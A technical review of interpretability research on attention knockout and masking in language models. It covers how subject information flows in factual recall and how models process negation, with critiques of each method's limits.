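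An all-layer knockout applied to a large population of SAE features would measure context dependence directly. As of October 2026, no such study seems to have been published, although one may exist under a different name. It would take fairly little compute, because masking is equivalent to running the token in isolation. For each feature, researchers could record the activation at many positions in ordinary text, look up the feature's activation when the token at each position is run alone, and report both values, including the positions where only one is above zero. Dooms and Wilhelm have come closest, by running the full vocabulary in isolation, but they reported which features activated and not how much of each feature's activation in ordinary text remained.

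## Factual recall: blocking attention to the subject

Attention knockout in its current form comes from research on how language models recall facts. Geva and colleagues gave models unfinished statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" and traced how information travels from the name to the end of the statement, where the model predicts "Apple". Although this was not their aim, the end of a name is a good place to study whether features depend on context, because a model can infer little about the company from "Music" until it combines that word with "Beats".

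### Cutting the prediction off from the subject

The experiments used the version of GPT-2 (2019) with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J (2021), with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The statements came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. Each statement has a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation ("is owned by"), and the model must supply the attribute ("Apple"). Geva and colleagues used only statements that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

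The model predicts the attribute at the last position, here the token "by". The researchers masked the attention edges from this position to every subject token, in all heads and in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer. They repeated this as they moved the window through the network. In separate runs, they blocked attention to the non-subject tokens instead.

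Blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the non-subject tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. A drop of 60% would reduce a probability of 0.5 to 0.2, so the model might still rank the right answer first.

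In GPT-2, the researchers also blocked every subject token except one. If the last subject token stayed visible, the prediction usually stayed the same. If only the first or the second-to-last stayed visible, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. So by the time the model uses the subject to make its prediction, most of the necessary information is at the subject's last token.

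All of these knockouts block edges that lead out of the name but leave the edges inside it open, so "Music" can still attend to "Beats". The results show that the state at "Music" matters for the answer, but they can't show whether that state depends on "Beats".

The statements had no start-of-text token, so the first position often held the beginning of the subject. Blocking attention to that position damaged the prediction whichever token it held. When Geva and colleagues left it open, the largest drop from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the non-subject tokens fell from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks stayed in the same layers, but their size depended heavily on attention to the first position, which may have had little to do with the subject or the relation. This is a good reason to leave the first token visible, as the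 first-plus-current mask does.

### What can be read at the end of a name

To find out what the subject's state contains, Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection, which multiplies the state at an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally turns the final state into logits, as if the model had ended at that layer. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of the content. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, they include "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark".

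The researchers turned this into a number, the attributes rate. If $T$ is the set of the 50 highest-scoring tokens and $A_s$ is a set of words related to subject $s$, then

$$\text{attributes rate} = 100 \times \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

The researchers built $A_s$ automatically. For each subject, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a keyword search and kept those that named the subject in the text or a title. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens shorter than three characters. On average, this left 1,154 candidates per subject for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J. Both models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 50 tokens drawn at random would score a little over 2%.

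At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers and came close to 50% in the upper ones, well above the rate at other positions. The researchers also applied the measure to the tokens' embeddings. When they took the highest-scoring token embedding for each subject, the average rate was 19.3% for GPT-2 and 28.6% for GPT-J. When they averaged the embeddings of all the subject's tokens into one vector, the rates were only 4.1% and 11.5%.

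Some attributes can therefore be read from a single token before the model has computed anything. The best token may not be the last one, so the average rate for the last token's embedding in GPT-2 is at most 19.3%. The remaining rise to almost 50% may come from the model recoding the last token or from the other tokens in the name, as with a feature that matches no embedding.

One example suggests that context matters. For "iPod Classic", the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 include "Edition", "Series" and "Mini", which would suit almost any product called "Classic". By layer 35, they include "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple", which "Classic" probably couldn't produce without "iPod" before it. For other subjects, the last token may be almost enough without context, such as when it is a rare surname.

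The direct test would apply a first-plus-current mask at the last subject token in every layer and measure the attributes rate at layer 40. If the rate stayed near 50%, the last subject token would be sufficient.

The attributes rate also depends on vocabulary projection, which Geva and colleagues call an approximation, especially in early layers. An early state may contain an attribute in a form that projection does not reveal, so the rate could rise simply because later states look more like final ones. The researchers consider this unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low for the embeddings and still rises in the last few layers, where projection works better. Even so, the measure misses anything that doesn't correspond to a token, and it counts any word that shares a paragraph with the subject, whether or not it names a real attribute.

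### Removing MLP and attention updates

Geva and colleagues next tested which parts of the network add the attributes. They set the output of either the MLP or attention to zero at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers, a method they call sublayer knockout. They then measured the attributes rate at a higher layer, which was layer 40 in GPT-2.

Cancelling the early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, compared with less than 30% for cancelling attention. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that the early MLPs are the main source of the attributes, and they call this process subject enrichment.

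As in the "natural gas" example, the MLPs may be working on a combination that attention has supplied, here "iPod" and "Classic". The 88% may therefore include both recoding of the last token and processing of the whole name, so these figures don't separate the effect of the token from the effect of context.

The drop of less than 30% for attention is also hard to interpret. The intervention covered ten of GPT-2's 48 layers, so the position could still receive information from earlier tokens in the other layers, and the drop may understate how much the attributes depend on the rest of the name. But setting attention to zero also removes information that comes from the position itself and from the first token, so the drop may instead overstate that dependence.

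In GPT-2, each MLP receives the residual stream after attention in the same layer has added its output, so even the first MLP can combine information from several tokens. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP work in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding, and its output for that token is the same in every context. A feature that depended only on this output would therefore be lexical.

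### Assembling a name from several tokens

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, later studied in more detail how models combine the pieces of a word, using activation patching on English words that the tokeniser splits. They located the process in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B (2023) and found two stages. Attention first carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, through the pieces in between if necessary. The MLP then combines this signal with the last piece's embedding.

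They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys needed between one and five layers, while models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, needed between five and ten. This illustrates the ambiguity in sublayer knockout, because the MLP does the combining but can't do it until attention has delivered the signal.

Attention patterns and weights give less direct evidence for the same process. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) measured how much the second token of a two-token word attends to the first. The attention weight was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90%. Single-token words initially attended much less to the preceding token. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) identified heads in GPT-2 whose weights favour attention between tokens that often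 occur together, such as "sap" and "iens".

To find out whether a feature responds to "Tower" anywhere or only after "Eiffel", a researcher has to block attention between the tokens of the name from the first layer on. Starting at layer 10 would probably be too late in most models, because the model may already have combined the tokens.

If GPT-2 needs five to ten layers to assemble a word, as Busigin and Pinter's result suggests, cancelling attention in the first ten should do serious damage, yet the loss of attributes was less than 30% on average. Later attention layers may make up for some of the loss. Many last tokens may also suggest enough related words by themselves, or the attributes rate may be too lenient a measure to reflect the damage. The published averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

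The effect of attention is not small in every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiment with windows of five layers, as part of a comparison of 17 models. They also changed the score, counting a token as correct if a separate model rated it close enough in meaning, rather than requiring an exact match with a candidate word.

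GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B (2024) depended mainly on early MLPs, as expected. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B (2024) and a DeepSeek model (2025) derived from it, blocking early attention also caused a substantial drop. The difference did not follow model families exactly. Blocking early attention caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B, while Llama 3.1 8B behaved like the GPT models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

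Choe and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models store many facts in their early attention layers. These layers may instead deliver the earlier parts of the subject's name, which the MLPs need to retrieve the facts. Setting the whole attention output to zero has the same effect in both cases. Masking only the edges to earlier subject tokens would show how much of the drop in recall comes from losing those parts of the name.

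A second intervention by Choe and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, restored a clean state at the last subject token, and measured how much this helped the prediction. They then held either attention or the MLPs at their values from the noisy run. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, holding the most influential attention layers reduced the benefit by 8%, compared with 84% for MLPs. Choe and colleagues suggest that attention had a small effect here because information took other routes through it, and they prefer the result from zeroing. But zeroing is the more drastic edit, so it may have caused some damage unrelated to the missing information.

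### What the last position takes from the subject

The last step in recall is to select one attribute from the many at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues studied this by projecting each attention update at the last position onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event when the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, attention updates produced an extraction event in at least one layer for 68.2% of the statements, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates.

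They then blocked different positions and counted again. The table gives the share of statements with at least one extraction event in attention.

| Positions blocked from the last position | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| The last subject token only | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| The non-subject positions | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
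| All except the last position | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| All except the first position | 0% | 0% |

Blocking either the subject or the rest of the statement more than halves the rate in GPT-2, so both matter. With only the last subject token and the last position visible, GPT-2 still reaches 44.4%. This fits the idea that most of the relevant information has gathered at these two positions by the time extraction happens. The GPT-J result fits less well, because the same restriction more than halves its rate.

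With only the first position visible, the rate is zero in both models, so the first position does not supply the answer. Blocking it still lowers the answer's probability, probably because this disturbs how the heads normally distribute attention, as blocking an attention sink would.

Attention does more than copy an attribute that already stands out. At the layers where extraction took place, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, whereas by definition it ranked first in the attention update. The attributes rate is also limited as a measure because it covers only the top 50 tokens, which often don't include the correct attribute.

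Geva and colleagues tested whether extraction needs the enriched subject by taking the subject tokens' states from layer 0 (the embeddings), 1, 5, 10 or 20 and using them as the input to attention in any later layer. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same with the non-subject tokens had a weaker effect.

For all positions, the largest improvement came from the first layer. With non-subject tokens, the rate was 5% when attention received their embeddings and 59% when it received their states after one layer. So the model processes these tokens very quickly, while the subject's states keep changing over more layers. The experiment compares early states with late ones, but it does not separate the effect of the token from that of its context, because even the states after one layer have already been through attention once.

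The attention heads' weights are evidence that some attributes come from single tokens. Geva and colleagues calculated which vocabulary items each head would promote if it read a token's plain embedding. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head ranked the correct attribute among its top ten items for one of the subject's tokens. One head maps "iPod" to "Apple", and another maps the "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Amsterdam".

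The second looks like a guess based on a typically Dutch piece of a name, which requires no knowledge of the person. Neither token is the last one in its subject, so its information would count as context at the last subject token. The calculation is also hypothetical, because in a real run the heads read states that several layers have already changed.

Researchers have since used knockout to study what MLPs do with information from other positions. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) looked at questions that require the model to list several correct answers without repeating any. It blocked attention from the last token to the subject or to previous answers and recorded how the MLP outputs changed. Any change must come from losing the information that attention normally carries from those tokens. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a feature by measuring the feature instead of the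 MLP output.

### Leakage and the size of the window

When an edge is blocked in only a few layers, information can still cross it in the others. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and they blocked edges across windows of several layers to reduce it. They argue that if blocking an edge harms the prediction, the edge is critical even if some information leaked. That reasoning holds when blocking has an effect, but when it has none, the edge may be unimportant or the information may have arrived before the window began.

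In the extraction table, attention in GPT-2 still produced the right answer for 32.9% of the statements with every position blocked except the last. A last word like "by" isn't enough to identify the owner of Beats Music, so in most of these cases the last position must have collected information about the rest of the statement in layers that the knockout did not cover.

Information can also travel indirectly through other positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", "owned" can read from "Music" in an early layer, and "by" can read from "owned" in a later one. Masking the edge from "by" to "Music" in all 48 layers would leave this route open. A first-plus-current mask over all layers blocks such indirect routes.

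Blocking all layers is too coarse to show where information moves, so the researcher has to choose a window of layers to block. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The overall pattern stayed the same, and larger windows produced larger drops. The one exception was a single-layer window in GPT-2, where blocking attention to the relation had no noticeable effect. If they had tested only one layer at a time, they might have concluded that the last position does not need to attend to the relation at all.

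*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* made a similar comparison in Mamba models of several sizes, with windows of 1 to 15 layers. Small windows produced short, sharp drops that could be traced to particular layers, while large windows produced bigger, smoother drops that were harder to locate. The subject consistently mattered most in the later middle layers.

A window with the same number of layers can be a very different intervention in a small model, because it covers more of the network's depth. Nine layers make up 37.5% of the smallest Mamba model, compared with 19% of the GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used. The smallest models seemed to behave differently from the larger ones with this window, but they looked much more alike with smaller windows. Researchers comparing models should therefore set the window as a share of the network's depth, or at least check that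 the result holds for several window sizes.

### What changed in Mamba models

Mamba models (2023 and 2024) have no softmax attention, but they must still move information from the subject to the answer. *Mamba Knockout* compared them with GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models in its main comparison got right. In every model, blocking the route from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the answer. The result also held for Llama 3 and Mistral models.

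Other GPT-2 findings did not hold for the Mamba models. GPT-2 depended on the relation in its earliest layers, but the Mamba models depended on it only in later ones. The Mamba models also lacked GPT-2's strong dependence on the first position, which is consistent with the idea that this dependence comes from the softmax.

In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's route to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. This result remains unexplained. Losing information doesn't normally make a model almost certain, so a change under knockout need not reflect the value of the information that the blocked edge carried.

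The same study divides the channels of a Mamba layer into "context-dependent" and "context-independent" features by how slowly each channel's memory decays, which the researchers calculated from the weights. This report uses those terms differently for SAE features. Blocking the slowest-decaying third of channels between the subject and the last token had almost the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-decaying third did very little. This shows which channels carry information about the subject over a distance, but not whether any particular activation depends on earlier tokens.

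An earlier study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), gives clearer evidence that the model has to assemble names. The researchers tested 700 facts on the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. They could not easily block a single edge between two tokens, so they stopped a token from passing information to any later token. They did this in windows of ten layers, replacing the token's input to the mixing step with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

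When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked attention to all the subject tokens, the answer's probability fell in two ranges of layers. They attribute the first drop, in the early layers, to the model combining the tokens of the name. In the second range, layers 43 to 48, information about the subject moves to later tokens. When they blocked attention to only the last subject token, blocking in the very early layers lowered the probability less, and the clearest drop came around layers 20 and 21. They suggest that the model needs to have recognised the full name by then.

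They also point out that the subject's last token may not hold all the information. In "Eiffel Tower", the tokens of "Eiffel" are more informative than "Tower", and later tokens can read from them directly. Their intervention blocks the indirect paths that a single-edge knockout leaves open, but it also changes every position between the subject and the answer, so they make no strong claim about what the last position does.

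### What changed in other languages

Subject information also moves late in multilingual models. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM, and the encoder-decoder model mT5. They blocked attention in about 18% of the layers at a time, close to the share in the original experiments. In all three models, the prediction depended most on the subject in the later layers, and the patterns were similar across languages.

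The order of relation and subject was less consistent. In XGLM, blocking the non-subject tokens did the most harm in early layers but continued to do some through the final layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, the harm peaked twice, once in early layers and once in late ones. Fierro and colleagues therefore conclude that the relation does not strictly come before the subject, and that knockout alone can't trace the relation's path. The non-subject tokens include everything from the verb to function words, and also indicate which language the answer should be in.

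MLPs played a larger part in extraction than in GPT-2. In XGLM and EuroLLM, they often produced an answer that attention had not already produced, although attention still dominated for English. In mT5, most extraction took place in the decoder's attention to the encoder.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, ran attention knockout on Llama 3.2 3B (2024) with windows of six layers. They marked the relation words by hand, such as "religion" in "The official religion in Thailand is", instead of treating all non-subject tokens as the relation. The patterns were very similar in English and the five other languages. Information from the subject and the relation both reached the last position between layers 10 and 20, so the two stages were less clearly separate than in GPT-2.

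Despite the similar patterns, the model answered 61% of the test questions correctly in English and 20% in the other languages. Lu and colleagues found that attention extracted the correct answer less often when the prompt was not in English, even though information moved through the same layers. Knockout could identify those layers, but it could not measure how much useful information moved through them.

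## Negation: leaving a position only the first token and itself

In factual recall, separate parts of a sentence can each make the answer more likely, as "Colosseum" and "country" do for "Italy", and a model can add up their contributions. Zhou and colleagues studied negation because addition is not enough there. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely, while "not" doesn't make any particular animal more likely. The model has to combine the two words to rank "dog" above "frog". Their experiments are the fullest use so far of the first-plus-current mask, and they also show why the layer where the mask begins matters.

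### Why the words can't simply add up

Replacing "indeed" with "not" before "an amphibian" should lower the score of "frog" relative to "dog", but the same replacement before "a mammal" should raise it. If every word made a fixed contribution to the scores, the replacement would change the relative score by the same amount in every sentence, so it could not do both.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, provide a clean test of this on a related task. The model reads an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and chooses between true, false and unknown. If both sentences describe the same event, the claim is true when both are affirmative or both are negative, and false otherwise. Let $R$ be the score for "true" minus the score for "false", with the first sign standing for the assumption and the second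 for the claim. If the two sentences contributed independently, then

$$R_{++} + R_{--} = R_{+-} + R_{-+}$$

Averaged over 4,000 prompts, $R$ was positive for both cases on the left and negative for both on the right, in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. The equation therefore fails, and these models must be combining the two polarities somewhere, though we can't tell where from the scores alone. Doan and colleagues also chose models that could do the task. Of the seven they tried, only three scored above 85% on all their behavioural tests.

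### Construction and suppression

Zhou and colleagues made 648 pairs of prompts from 162 questions, each phrased four ways. They wrote 81 of the questions by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4. Each pair has a positive prompt ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a"), a negated one with "not" or a similar word, and a one-token answer to each, here "frog" and "dog". The model gets the negated prompt right if it scores "dog" higher than "frog", so random guessing would be right half the time. The model can be right even if its top answer is neither of the two.

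They tested six base models (models without instruction tuning) of about 7 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. All six got more than 91% of the positive prompts right but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation moved the model's preference towards the right answer. The negation did affect the models, but often too weakly to change which answer they preferred. Larger or newer models can have this weakness too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among the cases where each model had answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer under negation in only 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%.

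Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could process "not Y". Under the construction hypothesis, the model builds a representation of the whole phrase, such as the vector for "not gas" described earlier, and this representation promotes the right answers. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes everything that fits the topic, such as all animals, and then lowers the scores of those with property Y.

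The construction hypothesis predicts a feature that is active after "not gas", is inactive after "gas" alone, and promotes words like "solid". Under the suppression hypothesis, a feature for gases could respond to "gas" the same way with or without "not", as long as later components reversed or weakened its effect on the output. A model could therefore process negation correctly even if all its features at "gas" were lexical.

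### The mask and its justification

The first-plus-current mask is attention knockout applied to every edge except two, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They keep the first token because heads seem to attend to it by default. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start-of-text token, which keeps its change to the current state as small as possible. Masking the first token as well would remove this default. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the start-of-text token can badly damage models trained to rely on it, even though some of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

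The mask also leaves most of the last token's attention in place (63.9% to 79.5% on average, depending on the model). Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the mask may not disrupt the model too severely.

That is reasonable for the model as a whole, but a head that carries "not amphibian" to the last position is probably far from the average, and the mask changes its output much more. The average also doesn't separate the first token from the current one.

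### Masking from a late layer onwards

Zhou and colleagues applied the mask either from a chosen layer through the last one (the cumulative form) or only across a few neighbouring layers (the windowed form). In both cases they measured the effect at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

With the cumulative form, masking the other positions too makes no difference. Once the mask begins, the last position attends only to itself and the first token, so whatever is computed at the positions in between from then on cannot affect it.

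They tried every starting layer and recorded the best result on the negated prompts.

| Model | Attention on first and current token | Negated prompts right, no mask | With mask from best layer | Best starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 79.5% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 78.0% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| Qwen3 | 70.3% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
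| Gemma 2 | 67.9% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo 2 | 63.9% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Removing information from the late layers made every model better at negation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late attention heads respond to "amphibian" by promoting "frog", which often occurs near it, regardless of "not". *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports something similar for instructions not to mention a word. Disabling attention heads one at a time showed that a few heads in the middle layers made the forbidden word more likely.

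Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used to measure the gains inflates the figures slightly, and the 648 prompts come from only 162 questions. Still, that choice is unlikely to explain gains of 8 to 21 points in all six models. The masked models remain far from reliable and get about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

Skipping the late layers entirely and projecting an intermediate state onto the vocabulary also helped in every model, but usually less than the mask did. In Llama 3.1 it raised accuracy only to 53.6%. Projection discards both the late attention and the late MLPs, while the mask keeps the MLPs running on the information the last position has already collected. The difference suggests that these MLPs help turn that information into an answer.

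This experiment also shows that a late mask leaves in place the context that a position gathered earlier. At layer 17, the last position of a Llama prompt already contains information about animals, amphibians and negation. Without that information, it would hold little more than the final word "a", and no later computation could tell that "dog" was a better answer than "frog". The improvement therefore depends on context that arrived before the mask. This suited Zhou and colleagues, who were looking for harmful late attention, but a researcher trying to remove a feature's context would remove very little of it with the same mask.

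### Masking a few layers, and the comparison with patching

The windowed form locates the layers that bring the negation to the last position. Masking attention around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. Masking it around layer 17 raised accuracy, consistent with the cumulative result, and masking it in much later layers had little effect. The pattern was similar in Mistral.

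For this test, Zhou and colleagues compared the average score of several right answers with that of several wrong ones, so that a layer would have to matter for the concept and not just for one word like "dog". This raised Llama's accuracy without masking from 50.5% to 54.6%.

They also ran a version of path patching, which copies an activation from one run into another along chosen routes. They copied the attention output at the last position from the run on the positive prompt into the run on the negated prompt, in several neighbouring layers at once. The results pointed to the same middle layers.

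Zhou and colleagues nevertheless consider masking the cleaner test. If patching changes the preferred answer from "dog" to "frog", the run may have lost "not amphibian" or gained support for "frog" from the positive prompt. Masking copies nothing from another prompt, so the same change must come from something the run has lost. Masking also needs no second prompt, which makes it useful for studying features in ordinary text, where matched prompts are rare.

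The argument is right about imported content, but masking is also ambiguous. It removes everything the last position would have read in those layers, including "animal" and "amphibian" as well as "not". In a patching experiment, the positive prompt differs only in the negation, so most of the other information stays. A drop under masking could mean that those layers carry "not amphibian", or that they carry "amphibian", which the model needs in order to apply the negation.

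Some evidence supports the second possibility. When Zhou and colleagues moved the start of the cumulative mask through the network, accuracy on the positive prompts had nearly reached its normal level by the layer that was best for negation. The earlier layers, including those around layer 14, may therefore supply what the model needs for positive answers too. Applying the windowed mask to positive prompts would show how much of the drop is specific to negation. Masking also increases the remaining attention weights, so it isn't a pure removal either. Agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either one alone, since they fail in different ways.

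The windowed result also depends on the attention weights outside the masked layers, which Zhou and colleagues kept as they were in the unmodified negated run. This stops the edit from changing where later layers attend, but negation may work partly by changing where they attend. In cases where Gemma 3 12B changed its answer, Yoon and colleagues found a head in layer 31 that gave 36.3% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the ordinary question and 8.6% in the negated one. If a researcher masks the middle layers but keeps the later weights from the negated run, such a head keeps the low attention it had in that run, and the test would underestimate how much the middle layers contribute to suppression.

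### Context that arrives before the mask

The model has to combine "not" and "amphibian" before it can represent the phrase. Zhou and colleagues looked for this at the last token of Y, the negated expression. They collected the states at that position from the positive and negated prompts, reduced them to two dimensions, and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out pairs by layer 4.

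The token at that position is the same in both prompts, so the difference must have come through attention. Nearly all of the difference that a classifier needs arrived within the first four layers, so a first-plus-current mask that starts at layer 5 is too late to stop information about "not" from reaching the "amphibian" position.

An invented example shows the effect on a measurement. A researcher reads a feature at "gas" in layer 14. The token itself contributes 0.6 to the feature's pre-activation. Attention to "not" adds 0.4 in layer 2, 0.5 in layer 3, 0.3 in layer 4 and 0.2 in layer 9, which brings the total to 2.0, above the threshold of 0.8. For simplicity, we ignore the growth of the remaining attention weights and any interaction with the MLPs.

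| Mask at "gas" starts at layer | Pre-activation | Activation kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 5 to 9 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 10 to 14 | 2.0 | 100% |

The feature depends on "not", because the current token alone doesn't bring it to its threshold. If the mask starts at layer 5, the feature keeps 90% of its activation, and the researcher would probably call it lexical. Masking only layer 14 would leave 100% of the activation, which would seem to confirm this.

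Starting the mask at the first layer avoids the mistake and gives the same answer as running the token alone. Later starting layers are still worth testing, because a plot of the remaining activation against the starting layer shows when the feature receives its context, which running the token alone can't show. If the activation is already high when the mask covers every layer, the current token is sufficient. If it starts at zero and rises between layers 3 and 5, the feature depends on context that arrives early.

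Decoding "not" at a position shows that information about "not" is present there, but the model may not have combined it with the word yet. Zhou and colleagues found that negated states differ from positive ones in roughly the same direction whatever the word, and they consider it plausible that the state at this stage is a sum of "not" and the word. A feature for amphibians could then ignore the added direction and remain lexical, while another feature could respond to that direction whatever the word, and neither would combine the two. Decoding also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

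Doan and colleagues come closer to showing that it does. They used Distributed Alignment Search, a method that learns which part of a state to exchange between two prompts so that the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. At the last token of the claim, exchanging the part that represents the claim's polarity gave the predicted answer in 88.1% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini, even on their lowest-scoring control test. At the token just before the answer, the figures were much lower. So the last token of a sentence can hold information about an earlier negation, and the model's answer depends on that information.

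Negation can also travel through words other than the one it applies to. Yoon and colleagues traced how the effect of "not" reached the last position in Gemma 3 12B by replacing parts of the attention output with those from the matching prompt, in windows of four layers. The direct route accounted for about 1.3% of the change in preference. A much larger effect went from "not" to words that name the type of answer, such as "the capital of", mainly in layers 8 to 11. The effect then passed from these and other words to the last position in layers 22 to 25. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, likewise finds that the models first integrate negation into the information about the relation, then pass the result on in middle to late layers.

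Blocking only the edge from the last position to "not" would therefore hardly change the answer, even though the model uses the negation. The first-plus-current mask also blocks the indirect routes, but we can't tell from it which words carried the negation.

The layer numbers in these studies aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues measured the layer at which a classifier could detect "not" in Llama, while Yoon and colleagues measured the layer at which moving it affected the answer in Gemma, using different prompts. Information may be readable several layers before it has its main effect. The earlier of the two layers is the safer guide to where a mask should begin.

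### What the middle layers promote and suppress

The masks show that attention around layer 14 matters, but not whether it delivers a constructed "not Y" or the means to suppress Y. To find out, Zhou and colleagues projected the attention output at the last position onto the vocabulary, for layers 10 to 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. For "not gas", the highest-scoring tokens included "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" they included "inland". A separate language model then marked which of the ten highest-scoring tokens in each layer expressed "not Y".

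It found at least one such token for more than 80% of the examples. For more than 30%, it also found words related to Y among the lowest-scoring tokens, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Both percentages were highest at layer 14, where masking had done the most damage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both mechanisms but relies more on construction.

The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because nine layers with ten tokens each give every example 90 chances to produce a match. Suppose the annotating model wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated tokens, and its mistakes were independent. It would then find a match by accident in

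$$1 - 0.98^{90} \approx 84\%$$

of the examples. The real rate of accidental matches is probably lower, since neighbouring layers promote similar tokens and the instructions told the annotator to leave out doubtful cases. But the worked example in those instructions accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable", which is a generous reading. The same annotation on positive prompts would supply a baseline. The peak at layer 14 is more convincing than the percentage, because accidental matches have no reason to be most common where the mask has its greatest effect.

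Comparing 80% with 30% doesn't show which mechanism is stronger, either. The lowest-scoring tokens reveal suppression only if attention actively lowers a word's score. The head that Yoon and colleagues studied instead stops retrieving "Madrid" because it attends less to "Spain", and a head that only contributes less to a word's score doesn't place that word among the lowest-scoring tokens.

Their interventions do suggest that promoting an alternative has the larger effect, at least where negation fails. In cases where the model repeated its original answer despite the negation, removing what the selected heads took from words like "Spain" reduced the share of repeated answers only from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the changes that negation caused in 256 MLP neurons reduced it to 58.6%.

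However, these neurons tend to favour the same few candidates within a category whatever the original answer was, so the model may answer "Paris" for any country's capital and then fail when the country is France. The model here combines "not" with the type of answer but hardly at all with the particular answer it should exclude, so these neurons don't construct "not Y" in Zhou and colleagues' sense. The difference may come from the questions, because nearly any other city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", while "not a gas at room temperature" requires the model to use the word "gas".

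Negation also does not erase the word it applies to. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how well a concept could be recovered from a model's states after an instruction to suppress it. Recovery was somewhat worse than after an ordinary mention but far better than when the concept was absent. A feature for the negated concept may therefore stay active, which is consistent with the feature depending on either context or the current token.

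### Thirteen features

Zhou and colleagues finally looked for individual SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that turn the negated phrase into an answer. They first selected MLPs after layer 14 and then scored the features in those MLPs' outputs. Let $d$ be the output direction for the right answer minus the one for the wrong answer, and $C_k(P)$ the amount that feature $k$ contributes along $d$ on prompt $P$. The score is

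$$S_k = C_k(P_{\text{negated}}) - C_k(P_{\text{comparison}})$$

where the comparison is either the positive prompt or the negated prompt with the mask in place. A high score means that the feature supports the right answer more when the negation is available to the last position.

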